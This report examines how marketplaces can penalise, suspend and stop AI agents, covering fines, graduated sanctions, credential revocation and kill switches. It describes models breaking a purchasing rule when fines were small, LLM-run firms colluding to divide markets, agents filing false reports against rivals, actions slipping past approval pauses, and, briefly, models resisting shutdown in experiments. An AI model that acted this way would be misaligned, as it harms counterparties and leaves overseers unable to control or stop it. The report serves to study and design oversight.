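The deterrence condition assumes that whoever decides to cheat compares the gains with the losses. An owner who designs an agent to cheat probably does. But an agent that arrives at a harmful strategy by itself may consider the owner's loss only if its instructions, memory or training lead it to.

Penalties built into training can have a strong effect. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which simple pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high. When the researchers added a penalty to the learning rule for prices above the market average, collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. But a marketplace can't change an outside agent's learning rule, and a language model that has finished training doesn't learn from a forfeited deposit unless someone tells it about the loss or retrains it.

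In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether language models respond to penalties they are told about. They asked twelve models to recommend a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and an uncertified one charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time. Compliance fell by 4 to 21 points for the other five, though some of these drops could be chance, because each figure comes from at most 25 trials. When Gemini was told that an audit was likely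 and that the fine was $7,200, it again complied every time.

The models that changed their behaviour acted as the deterrence condition predicts, since a fine equal to the saving deters only if the audit is certain. But these models had obeyed the rule when no fine was mentioned, so the small fine was worse than none. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated the fine as a price.

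A marketplace should therefore phrase its rules as commands wherever agents will read them, and can put the amounts of small fines in the owner's contract instead. Publicising penalties may also help. When the rule was worded more softly and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, compared with 92% when it learned that another company had been fined.

Pressure from the people an agent works for can outweigh a penalty. With the softer wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline. The purchases were simulated and nobody paid a fine, so the experiment measures how models respond to a description of a penalty, not to losing money.

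Other experiments also give mixed results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contribute tokens to a shared pot. When players could pay to punish each other, people contributed about 12 more tokens in the final round, but agents contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer. The agents tended to punish those who had contributed more, which may explain why their contributions fell. In a similar game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents preferred rewards to punishments, and the best of them contributed about as much as people.

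By contrast, *Law in Silico* (2025) reports that simulated crime rates fell as stated punishments became more severe. The model was role-playing citizens, so the result may reflect what it has learned about people rather than how it would act as a trading agent.

Penalizing the owner of a hijacked agent can give owners a reason to protect their agents, even though it cannot deter the hijackers. Suppose better security costs $100 a year and reduces the chance of a hijacking from 10% to 2%. Paying for it saves the owner money on average if a hijacking would cost them more than $1,250. But a large penalty also gives the owner a reason to hide a hijacking, so the operator should charge much less if the owner reports it promptly.

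The same reasoning applies to faulty agents. A penalty can persuade an owner to test an agent before letting it request refunds. If the fault came from a model update that the owner could not have known about, a penalty would prevent nothing, so the operator should only recover the money.

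## Escalating from warning to ban

A loss of $2,500 may deter an owner who plans refund fraud, but it would be far too harsh for one whose agent omitted a photograph from a claim. Graduated enforcement avoids this by starting with mild sanctions and increasing them for serious or repeated violations.

### Eight steps and the way back

Idowu and colleagues distinguish sanctions on an agent's objectives, capabilities and participation. Objective sanctions lower the reward or score the agent tries to maximise. Capability sanctions take away tools, shared memory or ways of contacting other agents. Participation sanctions can confine an agent to low-value or closely watched dealings, remove it for a fixed period, or bar it for good. A marketplace controls access to its own service, so it can restrict any agent's capabilities and participation there. It can influence an outside agent's objectives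 only indirectly, for example by fining an owner who then changes the agent's instructions.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes escalating sanctions for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. A marketplace also handles money, so it has more sanctions to choose from. In the table, the durations are examples, and the percentages are the minimum probabilities calculated earlier for the reseller's agent.

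| Step | Trigger | Evidence needed | Duration | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | First minor violation | A log entry that shows it | On record for 90 days | No further violation |
| Rate limit | Second minor violation | The same | 7 days | Ends automatically |
| Narrower permissions or lower spending cap | Repeated misuse of one function | Confirmed misuse of that function | Until the owner fixes the cause | A supervised trial |
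| Held payments | Doubts about particular payments | 5% probability of fraud | Up to 14 days | Review clears the payments |
| Fine | A violation the owner caused or carelessly allowed | More likely than not | One payment | Owner pays |
| Timed suspension | New violation after a fine | Over 50% | 7 days, then 30 | Repair, then a trial with low limits |
| Ban of the agent | Violation after a suspension, or one serious offence | Over 90%, with a second reviewer | Permanent | None, unless the finding was wrong |
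| Ban of the owner | Owner designed the abuse or replaced a banned agent | Over 90% for the owner's own part | Two years or more | New application |

An operator can also use a rate limit, a hold or a suspension as an emergency measure while it investigates. Idowu and colleagues suggest that a weak flag should lead only to closer scrutiny, stronger evidence to restricted communication, and high confidence to sanctions. Emergency measures should not count as strikes (confirmed violations on the record), because a few false alarms could then move an innocent owner halfway to a ban.

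Johnson initially keeps broken agents off the ladder of sanctions. If an agent's errors look random, the operator quarantines it, so its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue. If nobody repairs the agent in time, it moves onto the ladder. A malicious agent could add random errors to get this gentler treatment, but only until the time limit runs out. Johnson did not test any of the sanctions in the simulation.

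If a banned owner is a company, the ban also needs to cover the people behind it, who could otherwise start another company. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian case in which two waste companies agreed to raise prices. The court fined both companies and barred their former chief executives from managing any corporation for five years.

### Reasons to start with a warning

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she observed that those that lasted often punished first offences lightly. A small fine reminds the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that they are not alone in following the rules. If a usually cooperative member breaks a rule in an emergency, a large fine could make them resentful and less willing to comply.

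Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a related argument about companies in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should start with persuasion and move on to warnings, penalties and finally the loss of a licence only if the company doesn't respond. Persuasion takes few resources, and treating every company as a criminal can destroy the goodwill of those that wanted to comply. But companies take persuasion more seriously if they know the regulator can and will use the harshest sanction.

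Both arguments depend on offenders wanting to stay. Ostrom's farmers needed the same water every year. An owner who can easily open another account may not care about the later steps.

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds graduated sanctions to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if they cooperate. Each betrayal raises a player's counter, and the penalty is a fixed amount times that counter. The paper argues that agents which plan ahead will avoid even lightly punished violations, because each violation raises later penalties.

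Escalation works less well against an owner who plans to stop in time. Suppose each false claim earns $30, the operator catches half of them, and the fine starts at $20 and rises by $20 each time. An owner who stops after two fines will have made four false claims on average, earning $120 and paying $60. Continuing until the third fine would earn another $60 on average but add a $60 fine, so he has no reason to go on. The operator has limited the fraud, but the low early fines still leave the owner an average profit of $60.

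Theft, credential stealing and malware justify skipping the early steps, because a single incident can do more harm than a later fine could repair. The platform operator should suspend the agent at once and ban it if reviewers confirm the violation. The ban still requires the same standard of proof. If an outsider hijacked the agent, for instance, the operator still has to stop it but has no grounds for banning its owner.

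### A test on competing firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a ladder on AI agents that ran competing firms. Each simulated market had two firms and two products. In every round, each agent chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product then depended on the firms' combined output, an arrangement that economists call Cournot competition:

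P = α − Q / β

Here P is the price, Q is the number of units of that product, α is the price at which demand disappears, and β sets how slowly the price falls as output grows. The agents could not message each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes between rounds.

The experiment repeated one by Lin and colleagues (2024) with two firms and two products. Each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, each making only its cheaper product and facing no competition. With Lin and colleagues' values (α = 100 and β = 2), independent firms would each make about 47 units of the cheaper product and 27 of the other.

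Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division in two ways. The concentration of a product is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for a monopoly. A firm's specialisation is the standard deviation of its output across the two products divided by its average output per product, which is 0 if it makes equal amounts of both and 1 if it makes only one. For the independent firms in the example, concentration is 0.54 and specialisation is 0.27.

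They then calculated how far each measure exceeded its competitive level, as a percentage of that level. In the example, complete division would put concentration 86% above its competitive level. A run counted as severe collusion if concentration was more than 80% above its competitive level, if specialisation was more than 150% above its own, or if concentration was more than 50% above and specialisation more than 100% above.

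The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, smaller models from 2025. Each model competed against a copy of itself and against each of the others, for six configurations in total. Each of three conditions had 90 runs. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited collusion and market division and mentioned possible monitoring, but nobody enforced the prohibition. In the third, a program without a language model monitored the market for four signals and imposed sanctions.

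| Signal | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Synchronous move | Firms change their output by at least a set percentage in the same direction in one round |
| Variance collapse | The firms' outputs of a product stay close together for a set number of rounds |
| High concentration | One firm makes most of a product |
| Specialisation | A firm puts most of its output into one product |

A firm first received a warning without a fine. If the signals continued, it paid a fine of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm had to produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired. Firms could also earn credits by behaving competitively for two rounds, and each credit lowered the fine by one level. Before every round, each firm received a notice of its own status and its rival's.

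| Outcome | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 runs without rules and in five with enforcement. Enforcement lowered the average collusion level in all six configurations. The written prohibition did not reliably reduce collusion. The level fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast competed against itself but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini.

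The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took at least one enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times. Its own rules triggered another 244 requests for suspension, which it refused because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24. Suspensions were too rare to have prevented much collusion directly, although the threat of one may have helped. The large number of fines means that warnings often failed to stop the behaviour.

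### Whether escalation made the difference

The experiment gives good evidence that the whole package reduced market division, but it only compared enforcement with no enforcement. A flat fine of 100% from the first violation might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would need to run the same markets with flat fines that cost a typical offender as much as the graduated ones.

The notices may also have worked partly as advice. Firms under review were told to "diversify across commodities", which is almost exactly what the outcome measured, so a firm could lower its collusion score by following that advice even if it didn't care about fines. The written prohibition also listed specialisation as a violation, but firms under it did not learn each round how close they were to good standing. Testing the same notices without fines would help separate the effect of the advice from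 that of the fines.

The monitoring program used the same concentration and specialisation measures as the final score. Firms that learned to avoid those signals would therefore look less collusive, even if they kept prices high another way, such as by cutting their output of both products. Profits were 16% lower with enforcement than without rules, which is consistent with more competition, but the fines themselves caused part of the decline.

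Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several versions of the sanctions and kept one that worked well, although they then tested it on new runs. They used a single fixed text for the prohibition, so better wording might have narrowed the gap between the prohibition and the sanctions.

The simulated markets were also easier to police than real ones. There were only two firms, the program had access to the output of both, and neither could leave or return under another name.

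*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) comes closer to comparing gradual with immediate penalties. Its agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots, or shared a fishery, and could report each other for breaking the rules. Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors, because of either their instructions or training on unrelated harmful data. Many of them filed false reports to eliminate competitors. When every report led to removal, honest agents in the social media and chatbot settings disappeared almost as fast as the bad actors trained on harmful data.

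One alternative, Backfire, removed a reporter after a single report that a checking model rejected. Another, EscRepVote, let false reporters stay but gave their later reports less weight:

weight = (v + 2) / (v + 3 + k × f(f + 1) / 2)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that proved valid, f is the number that proved false, and k is the severity of the penalty. With k = 3, a new agent's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report, 0.17 after two and 0.10 after three. To return to 0.5, the agent would need two valid reports after one false report, but 17 after three.

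Ye and Steinhardt tested each rule in 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, and scored how well it removed violators without removing honest agents. EscRepVote scored higher than Backfire in seven combinations, including all six where the agents' instructions didn't mention abusing the reporting system. In one of those six, Backfire did worse than removing agents at random. Backfire scored higher in the other five combinations, where the instructions suggested or ordered such abuse. This fits the case for graduated penalties, since a single-strike rule works well against determined cheats but also removes honest agents that make mistakes.

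EscRepVote also outperformed a rule without escalation in 10 of the 12 combinations. However, the two rules also differed in that EscRepVote counted a false report for more than a valid one from the start. The escalating penalty was a loss of influence over future reports. Removal was still the only sanction for breaking the rules, with no warnings, fines or timed suspensions.

### Strikes and temporary blocks on human platforms

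Facebook made its early penalties milder in 2023. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, writes that the company would typically begin restricting accounts at the seventh violation, after warnings and explanations. More serious violations, such as child exploitation, would still bring immediate consequences. The old system quickly imposed long penalties, such as 30-day blocks, which frustrated people who had made mistakes. These penalties also made it harder for Facebook to spot patterns of violations and sometimes kept bad actors on the site for longer.

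Facebook's analysis found that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not violate its policies again within 60 days. This doesn't show that the warnings worked, because many of those users might have stopped without one. To measure the warnings' effect, the company would have to compare similar users who received different penalties.

Users can also remove a first strike by completing a short lesson on the rule they broke. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that more than 2.1 million Facebook users did so between January and April 2025. Nearly half of those who answered a survey said they had not known the rule, while over 35% said Facebook had misunderstood their post. Each user can take the lesson once in 12 months, and severe violations don't qualify. Meta said earlier that people who removed a strike became less likely to break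 the same rule again, but people who choose to take a lesson may already be more willing to comply.

Wikipedia's volunteer moderators can block editors temporarily. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block for offences such as personal attacks. It reports that 38.5% were blocked again within six months, although its introduction gives 18% for established members. Blocks longer than a day did not reduce repeat offences compared with shorter ones, but 30% of editors with long blocks left within a month, compared with 24% of those with short blocks.

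Editors who apologised were less likely to offend again, as were those whose blocks moderators shortened. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that the perceived fairness of a block matters more than its length. Their study can't establish this, since moderators tended to shorten blocks for editors who apologised, and those editors may have behaved better anyway.

Bans have mixed effects too. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that after Reddit closed many communities in 2020, toxicity fell by an average of 6.57% among affected users who stayed on the site, but a minority became much more toxic. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) cites earlier findings that many banned users leave, while a few evade the ban and continue their abuse.

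Evidence from human platforms supports explaining to users what they did wrong after a first violation, and gives little reason to expect longer temporary blocks to improve behaviour. It is less useful for deciding where to set the threshold for a harsher penalty, because none of these platforms is known to have randomly assigned users to different sequences of penalties.

### Fast, copied and forgetful agents

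A person can change their behavior after a warning, but an agent can commit seven violations before its owner reads the first one. If a person had to approve each step, a rule that applied only at the seventh violation would offer almost no protection against bursts like those on Moltbook. The operator therefore needs an automatic rate limit that takes effect immediately.

The operator also has to decide how many strikes to give for a burst of violations. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent send the same wrong claim 50 times in a minute. Fifty strikes would get the agent banned for one fault that its owner had no chance to correct. It would be fairer to count the burst as one violation and base its severity on the number of claims. Wrong claims the agent sends after the owner has had time to respond should count separately.

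Many agents also lack memory between sessions, and Johnson points out that they may not know in the next session that they are under a sanction. The platform therefore has to enforce the restriction itself, and warnings have to reach the owner as well as the agent. Johnson also wants agents and owners to be able to look up their status and the rules. As a counterpart to Facebook's lesson, a notice could include the text of the broken rule for the owner to add to the agent's instructions.

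Disapproval from other participants may matter less to an agent than to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that after a verified violation, everyone who deals with an agent should narrow what they let it do, and restore its standing once it has put things right. The paper says it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents would change an agent's later conduct. Narrower permissions would limit the harm either way.

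Copying is a bigger problem for bans. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who replaces a sanctioned Model A with Model A.1, which differs by 1%. No accepted rule determines when a modified agent becomes a new one. A marketplace can avoid the question by attaching strikes to the verified owner, so that replacing the agent doesn't clear the record.

Counting strikes across all of an owner's agents also reduces the profit from deliberately using up mild penalties. In the earlier example, an owner made $60 by stopping after two fines. With 50 agents and a separate ladder for each, he could make $3,000. If the operator counted strikes across all his agents, the third fine would be $60 whichever agent he used, and his expected profit would again be at most $60.

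Shared strikes can be unfair to a company with thousands of agents, which will have more violations than a company with two even if its agents are equally careful. The operator can adjust minor strikes for the number of dealings, counting only those with independent customers so that an owner can't lower its violation rate with fake trades. It should not make this adjustment for theft or malware. It should also take back the proceeds of every confirmed violation, including the first, so that an owner who only gets a warning doesn't keep the money.

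### One owner's path up the ladder

Suppose the reseller has three agents on the marketplace. The first requested the 14 refunds described earlier, and the operator held the money while checking the claims.

| Day | What the operator finds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 requests concern a faulty batch; two report damage to parcels still in transit | Pay the 12, refuse the two and send a notice |
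| 20 | Three more damage claims for parcels in transit, all within a minute | Count one violation and allow three refund requests a day for a week |
| 34 | Two more such claims | Require the owner's approval for every refund request |
| 48 | The owner approves a $60 claim with a photograph that resembles one in another listing | Hold the refund during a review |
| 50 | Reviewers confirm that the photograph is a copy | Refuse the refund and fine the owner $140 |
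| 65 | The second agent submits the same photograph with another claim | Suspend both agents for seven days |
| 80 | The second agent submits another copied photograph, and a second reviewer confirms it | Ban that agent |
| 83 | The owner registers a replacement under a false name | Ban the owner for two years |

Until day 34, the false claims could have come from a fault, a hijacking or the owner's instructions. Requiring the owner's approval limits the harm and produces evidence about him. He might have approved the photograph without looking closely, so the operator fines him on day 50 instead of banning him. The operator sets the fine by assuming that it catches 30% of such claims. The deterrence condition then requires the owner to lose $200, including the refused $60 refund. The operator bans him only after confirming that he opened the replacement account himself.

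Suppose instead that on day 34 the owner looks into the notice and finds that an extension has been reading "in transit" as "damaged". He installs a corrected version and sends the operator the log. The operator then lets the agent request 20 refunds with a person checking each one. If all 20 are correct, the agent can again request refunds without approval, and the earlier strikes expire after 90 days without another violation.

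## Suspending an agent and stopping work it has already started

Suspending an agent may not stop everything it has started. Payments it scheduled may still go out, and helpers it launched may keep running with their own credentials. An operator needs to know which activities each kind of stop ends, and to check afterwards that they have ended.

### Five kinds of stop

| Action | What it stops | What can continue | Can a platform do this to an agent hosted elsewhere? |
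|---|---|---|---|
| Block the account | New requests from that account | Orders the platform has already accepted; the owner's other accounts | Yes |
| Revoke credentials | Requests that use them, if services check for revocation | Jobs that do not check again; credentials the agent passed on | Only for credentials the platform issued |
| Freeze funds | Payments from the frozen balance | Posts, messages and payments from other wallets | Only for money the platform holds |
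| Halt the process | The agent's own program | Helpers and scheduled jobs on other machines | No |
| Halt a class of agents | All agents that share, for example, a model or an extension | Agents that hide what they run on | It can refuse them entry but not switch them off |

To halt an outside agent's program, a platform has to ask the owner, the company that hosts the agent, or the company that supplies its model. A model supplier can refuse the agent's requests, so the agent can't plan its next step. An owner who runs an open model at home doesn't depend on any supplier.

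Terms of service can give a platform a clear right to shut agents out. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Wells Fargo's online terms, effective from 24 November 2026, let the bank limit or end an agent's access at any time. The terms also treat any transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer, so the customer bears the risk if the bank stops the agent too late. If the agent logs in with the customer's password, revoking that password also locks the customer out.

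### How much an agent can spend before it stops

Suppose an online shop has an agent that buys translations of product descriptions on a marketplace, usually one every five minutes at $5 each. An outsider hijacks the agent and makes it buy 20 worthless translations a minute from his own seller account. The marketplace takes ten minutes to detect this and five to decide on a suspension, and the agent's credential stays valid for another hour. The exposure, meaning the value of the payments the agent can make before it stops, is

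20 × $5 × (10 + 5 + 60) = $7,500

The credential accounts for $6,000 of this. Many services check a credential's signature and expiry time themselves, without asking the issuer whether it has revoked the credential. This is fast, but a revoked credential keeps working until it expires.

| Arrangement | Minutes until payments stop | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Credential valid for another hour | 75 | $7,500 |
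| Credential valid for another five minutes | 20 | $2,000 |
| Revocation check at every call | 15 | $1,500 |
| The same, with an automatic hold at detection | 10 | $1,000 |

If the marketplace checks credentials at every call, payments depend on the service that stores the list of revoked credentials. If that service fails, the marketplace has to either refuse all payments or risk accepting revoked credentials. A sensible choice would be to refuse payments but still let agents read product listings.

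A spending limit works even before anyone detects the attack. A limit of $300 in any 60 minutes, five times the shop's usual spending, would allow at most $600 in 75 minutes. The limit also has to cover the agent's helpers. If the agent gave three helpers their own credentials and all four paid at the same rate, they could spend $30,000 without a limit.

### Why withdrawing permission does not end the work

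*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's work can continue after the agent has been shut down. An agent working for customer A puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the agent's task, revokes its credential and sees its program exit. A remote worker can still take the job from the queue and turn the reservation into a purchase, because nothing in that process checks the credential again. The operator can't simply shut down the worker, because it may also be doing legitimate work for customer B.

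One proposed standard for a complete stop is "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant of permission from which the agent's other permissions derive, such as a shop owner's authorisation for an agent to buy translations. The root is quiescent when nobody can use that grant to trigger another protected action, such as a payment, and the records account for every relevant action that services accepted before they stopped honouring the grant.

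Suspension begins with a cut, which retires the grant in a central record so that nobody can create new permissions from it. The cut does not block existing permissions, so every service that can carry out a protected action has to install a fence, a local barrier after which it rejects any request under the old grant. Each service also issues a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before the fence.

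The operator then has to account for messages in transit. One service could report an empty outbox just before sending a job, and the receiving service could report an empty inbox just before the job arrives. If the agent sent five jobs to other services before the cut, the records must show, for each job, whether a named recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Comparing totals is not enough, because a duplicate could hide a missing job.

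The worker can continue its separate jobs for B. It can continue a job that began under A's grant only if a current grant from B independently permits that job and the worker formally switches to B's grant.

A check on whether the agent's work has stopped returns "not quiescent" if there is evidence of live work, "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and "quiescent" otherwise. An operator that hears nothing from a service for an hour cannot assume that the work has stopped.

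Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 scenarios on local software. In the main comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the stop arrived. Cancellation failed to block the action in both scenarios where it was tested alone, even though the worker acknowledged it. A cut without a fence also failed to block the action. With both a cut and a fence, the simulated service rejected the action in both scenarios. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when another process had opened the records before the cut.

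All 17 scenarios produced the expected results, and a separately written checker rejected 44 records that had been altered to break the rules. But the tests involved no outside services, so they support the mechanism without showing that real services can provide it. If a service offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to query its unfinished work, its status stays indeterminate. A marketplace will often face this problem with outside agents, but it can still fence its own payment service, which blocks later payments there whatever the agent does elsewhere.

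### Whether stop commands take effect

Owners usually stop their agents through an agent framework, the software that turns a model's output into actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks. In all six, an action could still take effect after the program that requested cancellation had received confirmation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not interrupt. The tests used small programs without a language model, so they show that late actions are possible but don't measure how often they happen.

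Five of the frameworks can also pause to ask a person for approval. In all five, if the agent had started another action in the same step, that action went ahead while the person was still deciding, and a rejection came too late to prevent it.

Khan also tested real models and found that an action that should have waited went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. GPT-4o, an older model, failed in 133 of its 300 runs, while DeepSeek's model failed in none of its 300. Khan had chosen the three tasks because they tended to trigger the problem. On customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the failure is probably much rarer in ordinary use. These results don't measure how often cancellation fails.

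Khan built SoundGate, a gate outside the framework, and routed every action through it. None of the 1,200 runs leaked, and in a separate test the gate added about a millisecond per action. The gate works only if no action can bypass it, which an owner can try to ensure for its own agent. A marketplace can apply the same principle by having its payment service check every request.

Some systems don't guarantee a complete stop. *Airlock* (2026) compares their built-in controls. A2A, a protocol that agents use to delegate tasks to one another, lets an operator cancel tasks only one at a time and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. The CrewAI framework has limits on time and the number of steps but no stop command. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue working on them.

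*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports better results for the program it describes. In its tests, no new tool started after a stop, pending approval requests closed, and helpers in the same chat stopped. However, one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs, for an unknown reason. Operators should repeat such tests, because one success does not show that a stop is reliable.

### A suspension step by step

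The table follows the hijacked translation buyer. The marketplace decides to suspend it at 14:15.

| Step | What the marketplace does | How it checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new actions | Blocks the account and has the payment service refuse the old credential | Sends a test request with that credential |
| Cancel queued actions | Cancels 60 scheduled payments and withdraws two approval requests | Searches every queue for the agent's grant |
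| Reach helpers | Revokes the three helpers' permissions | Gets confirmation from each service that accepts them |
| Preserve evidence | Copies the logs, queues and messages, and asks the owner to keep the agent's files | Compares the hashes of the copies |
| Tell counterparties | Notifies sellers with open orders | Follows up on failed deliveries |
| Hand over unfinished work | Sends the owner a list of open orders | Confirms that a person has taken charge of each |

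The 60 scheduled payments would add $300 to the possible loss if the marketplace did not cancel them. The marketplace should also cancel retries, because a payment service may automatically resend a payment that failed a minute earlier.

To find a suspended agent's helpers, the marketplace needs a record of which agent passed permissions to which. It can revoke the permissions it issued, but it has to ask other services to revoke theirs. If a helper also works for another shop, the marketplace should remove only the permissions that came from the suspended agent.

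The marketplace and the owner should start collecting evidence as soon as new actions stop. The marketplace should mark queued payments as cancelled instead of deleting them, because they may reveal where the hijacker wanted to send the money. Halting the agent's program immediately can erase the text the model was working with, so the owner should first disconnect the agent from the network and save its memory, if possible.

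The notice to sellers should state which orders the suspension affects and whether to continue work on them. It should not call the agent's owner a fraudster, since the marketplace does not yet know who caused the payments. Sellers should also ignore new instructions from the agent, which may still be able to email them.

If an honest seller has not started work on an open order, the marketplace can cancel it and return the money. If the seller has finished a translation that the shop needed, the owner can approve it and the seller should be paid. Payments to the hijacker's account stay frozen until the investigation ends.

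An agent that resumes work after a stop needs an accurate account of what happened. If it wrongly believes a payment failed, it may pay again. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* proposes different messages for an action that did not run, one that did not finish, and one that nobody refused. The paper lists accurate reporting as an unresolved problem in its own program, which can report "denied, do not retry" when an approval request closed because of a stop.

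### Automatic circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts an activity automatically when a measurement passes a limit. The marketplace could, for example, hold an agent's payments once the agent makes ten in a minute. The hijacked agent would reach that limit in about half a minute, after spending $50. Weak evidence is enough to justify a brief hold, so the marketplace does not have to wait for a reviewer.

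An attacker who knows the limit on payments per minute could make nine a minute and spend $675 in the 15 minutes before a suspension. The spending limit of $300 in any 60 minutes would stop this in under seven minutes. After a halt, the marketplace can let a few payments through under supervision before it removes the hold.

Financial trading is the established model for such controls. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call "kill functionality". Trading venues must also be able to cancel a member's orders, including after a suspension. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits.

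The failure of Knight Capital's trading system in August 2012 shows why it matters to stop faulty work quickly. While processing 212 customer orders, the broker's software sent millions of orders into the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. A tested procedure for cutting off all orders would have let them stop the losses before looking for the cause.

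Trading controls work partly because orders pass through known firms and venues. An agent marketplace has similar control over its own orders, but it cannot cancel a purchase an agent made on another site. In both trading and agent marketplaces, a kill switch does not undo completed transactions. Someone must reverse those separately, if that is possible.

### The risks of having a switch

A broad halt can cut off people and agents that have done nothing wrong. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and worldwide access to the publicly released model resumed on 1 July. An operator can reduce this damage by keeping the records it needs for a narrower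 halt, such as a list of which agents use a compromised version of an extension.

Rivals may also trigger a suspension deliberately. If a circuit breaker suspends any seller that receives 100 orders in a minute, a competitor could place 100 one-cent orders for $1 and cost the seller a day's income. So the breaker should respond mainly to the agent's own actions, such as payments and posts. Complaints can justify a faster review, but the platform should count only one per owner.

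Anyone who can suspend agents can misuse that power. A marketplace that sells its own agents has a reason to halt competing ones, and a thief who obtains an administrator's password could stop every agent at once. The operator could require two people to approve halting a whole class of agents, record who ordered the halt and why, and have it expire unless someone renews it. A single employee should still be able to pause one agent, because waiting for a colleague would give a malicious agent more time to do harm.

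Stop commands also need authentication. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave the stranger administrator privileges. Some models have also resisted shutdown in experiments, so a shutdown switch should not depend on the agent's cooperation. One option is to put the switch on separate hardware. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes an NVIDIA platform that confines each agent and can quarantine one that tries to escape, but a marketplace could use this only for agents it hosts.

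### The banks' reviews

In November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents after the Hugging Face attack. According to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, four sources said the banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a malfunctioning or hijacked agent and identify any processes it had created.

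One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, since stopping an agent can interrupt this work. Banks were also limiting how long agents could run and preventing them from accessing passwords and activity records. The sources said no bank had been affected by a similar incident. The report's descriptions of reviews and tests come mostly from unnamed people, and it gives no results on how quickly or completely any bank's switch stops an agent.

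Because these banks run the agents under review, they can halt the programs themselves, which they cannot do with customers' outside agents.

### Legal powers to order a stop

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for governing AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these cover systems that are already running: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, and a South Korean law that provides for an emergency shutdown at an agency's request. Most of the others let authorities or companies suspend a service or withdraw someone's right to use it.

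The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Perez notes that no public authority can operate this stop itself. But the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and they would probably not cover an ordinary shopping agent.

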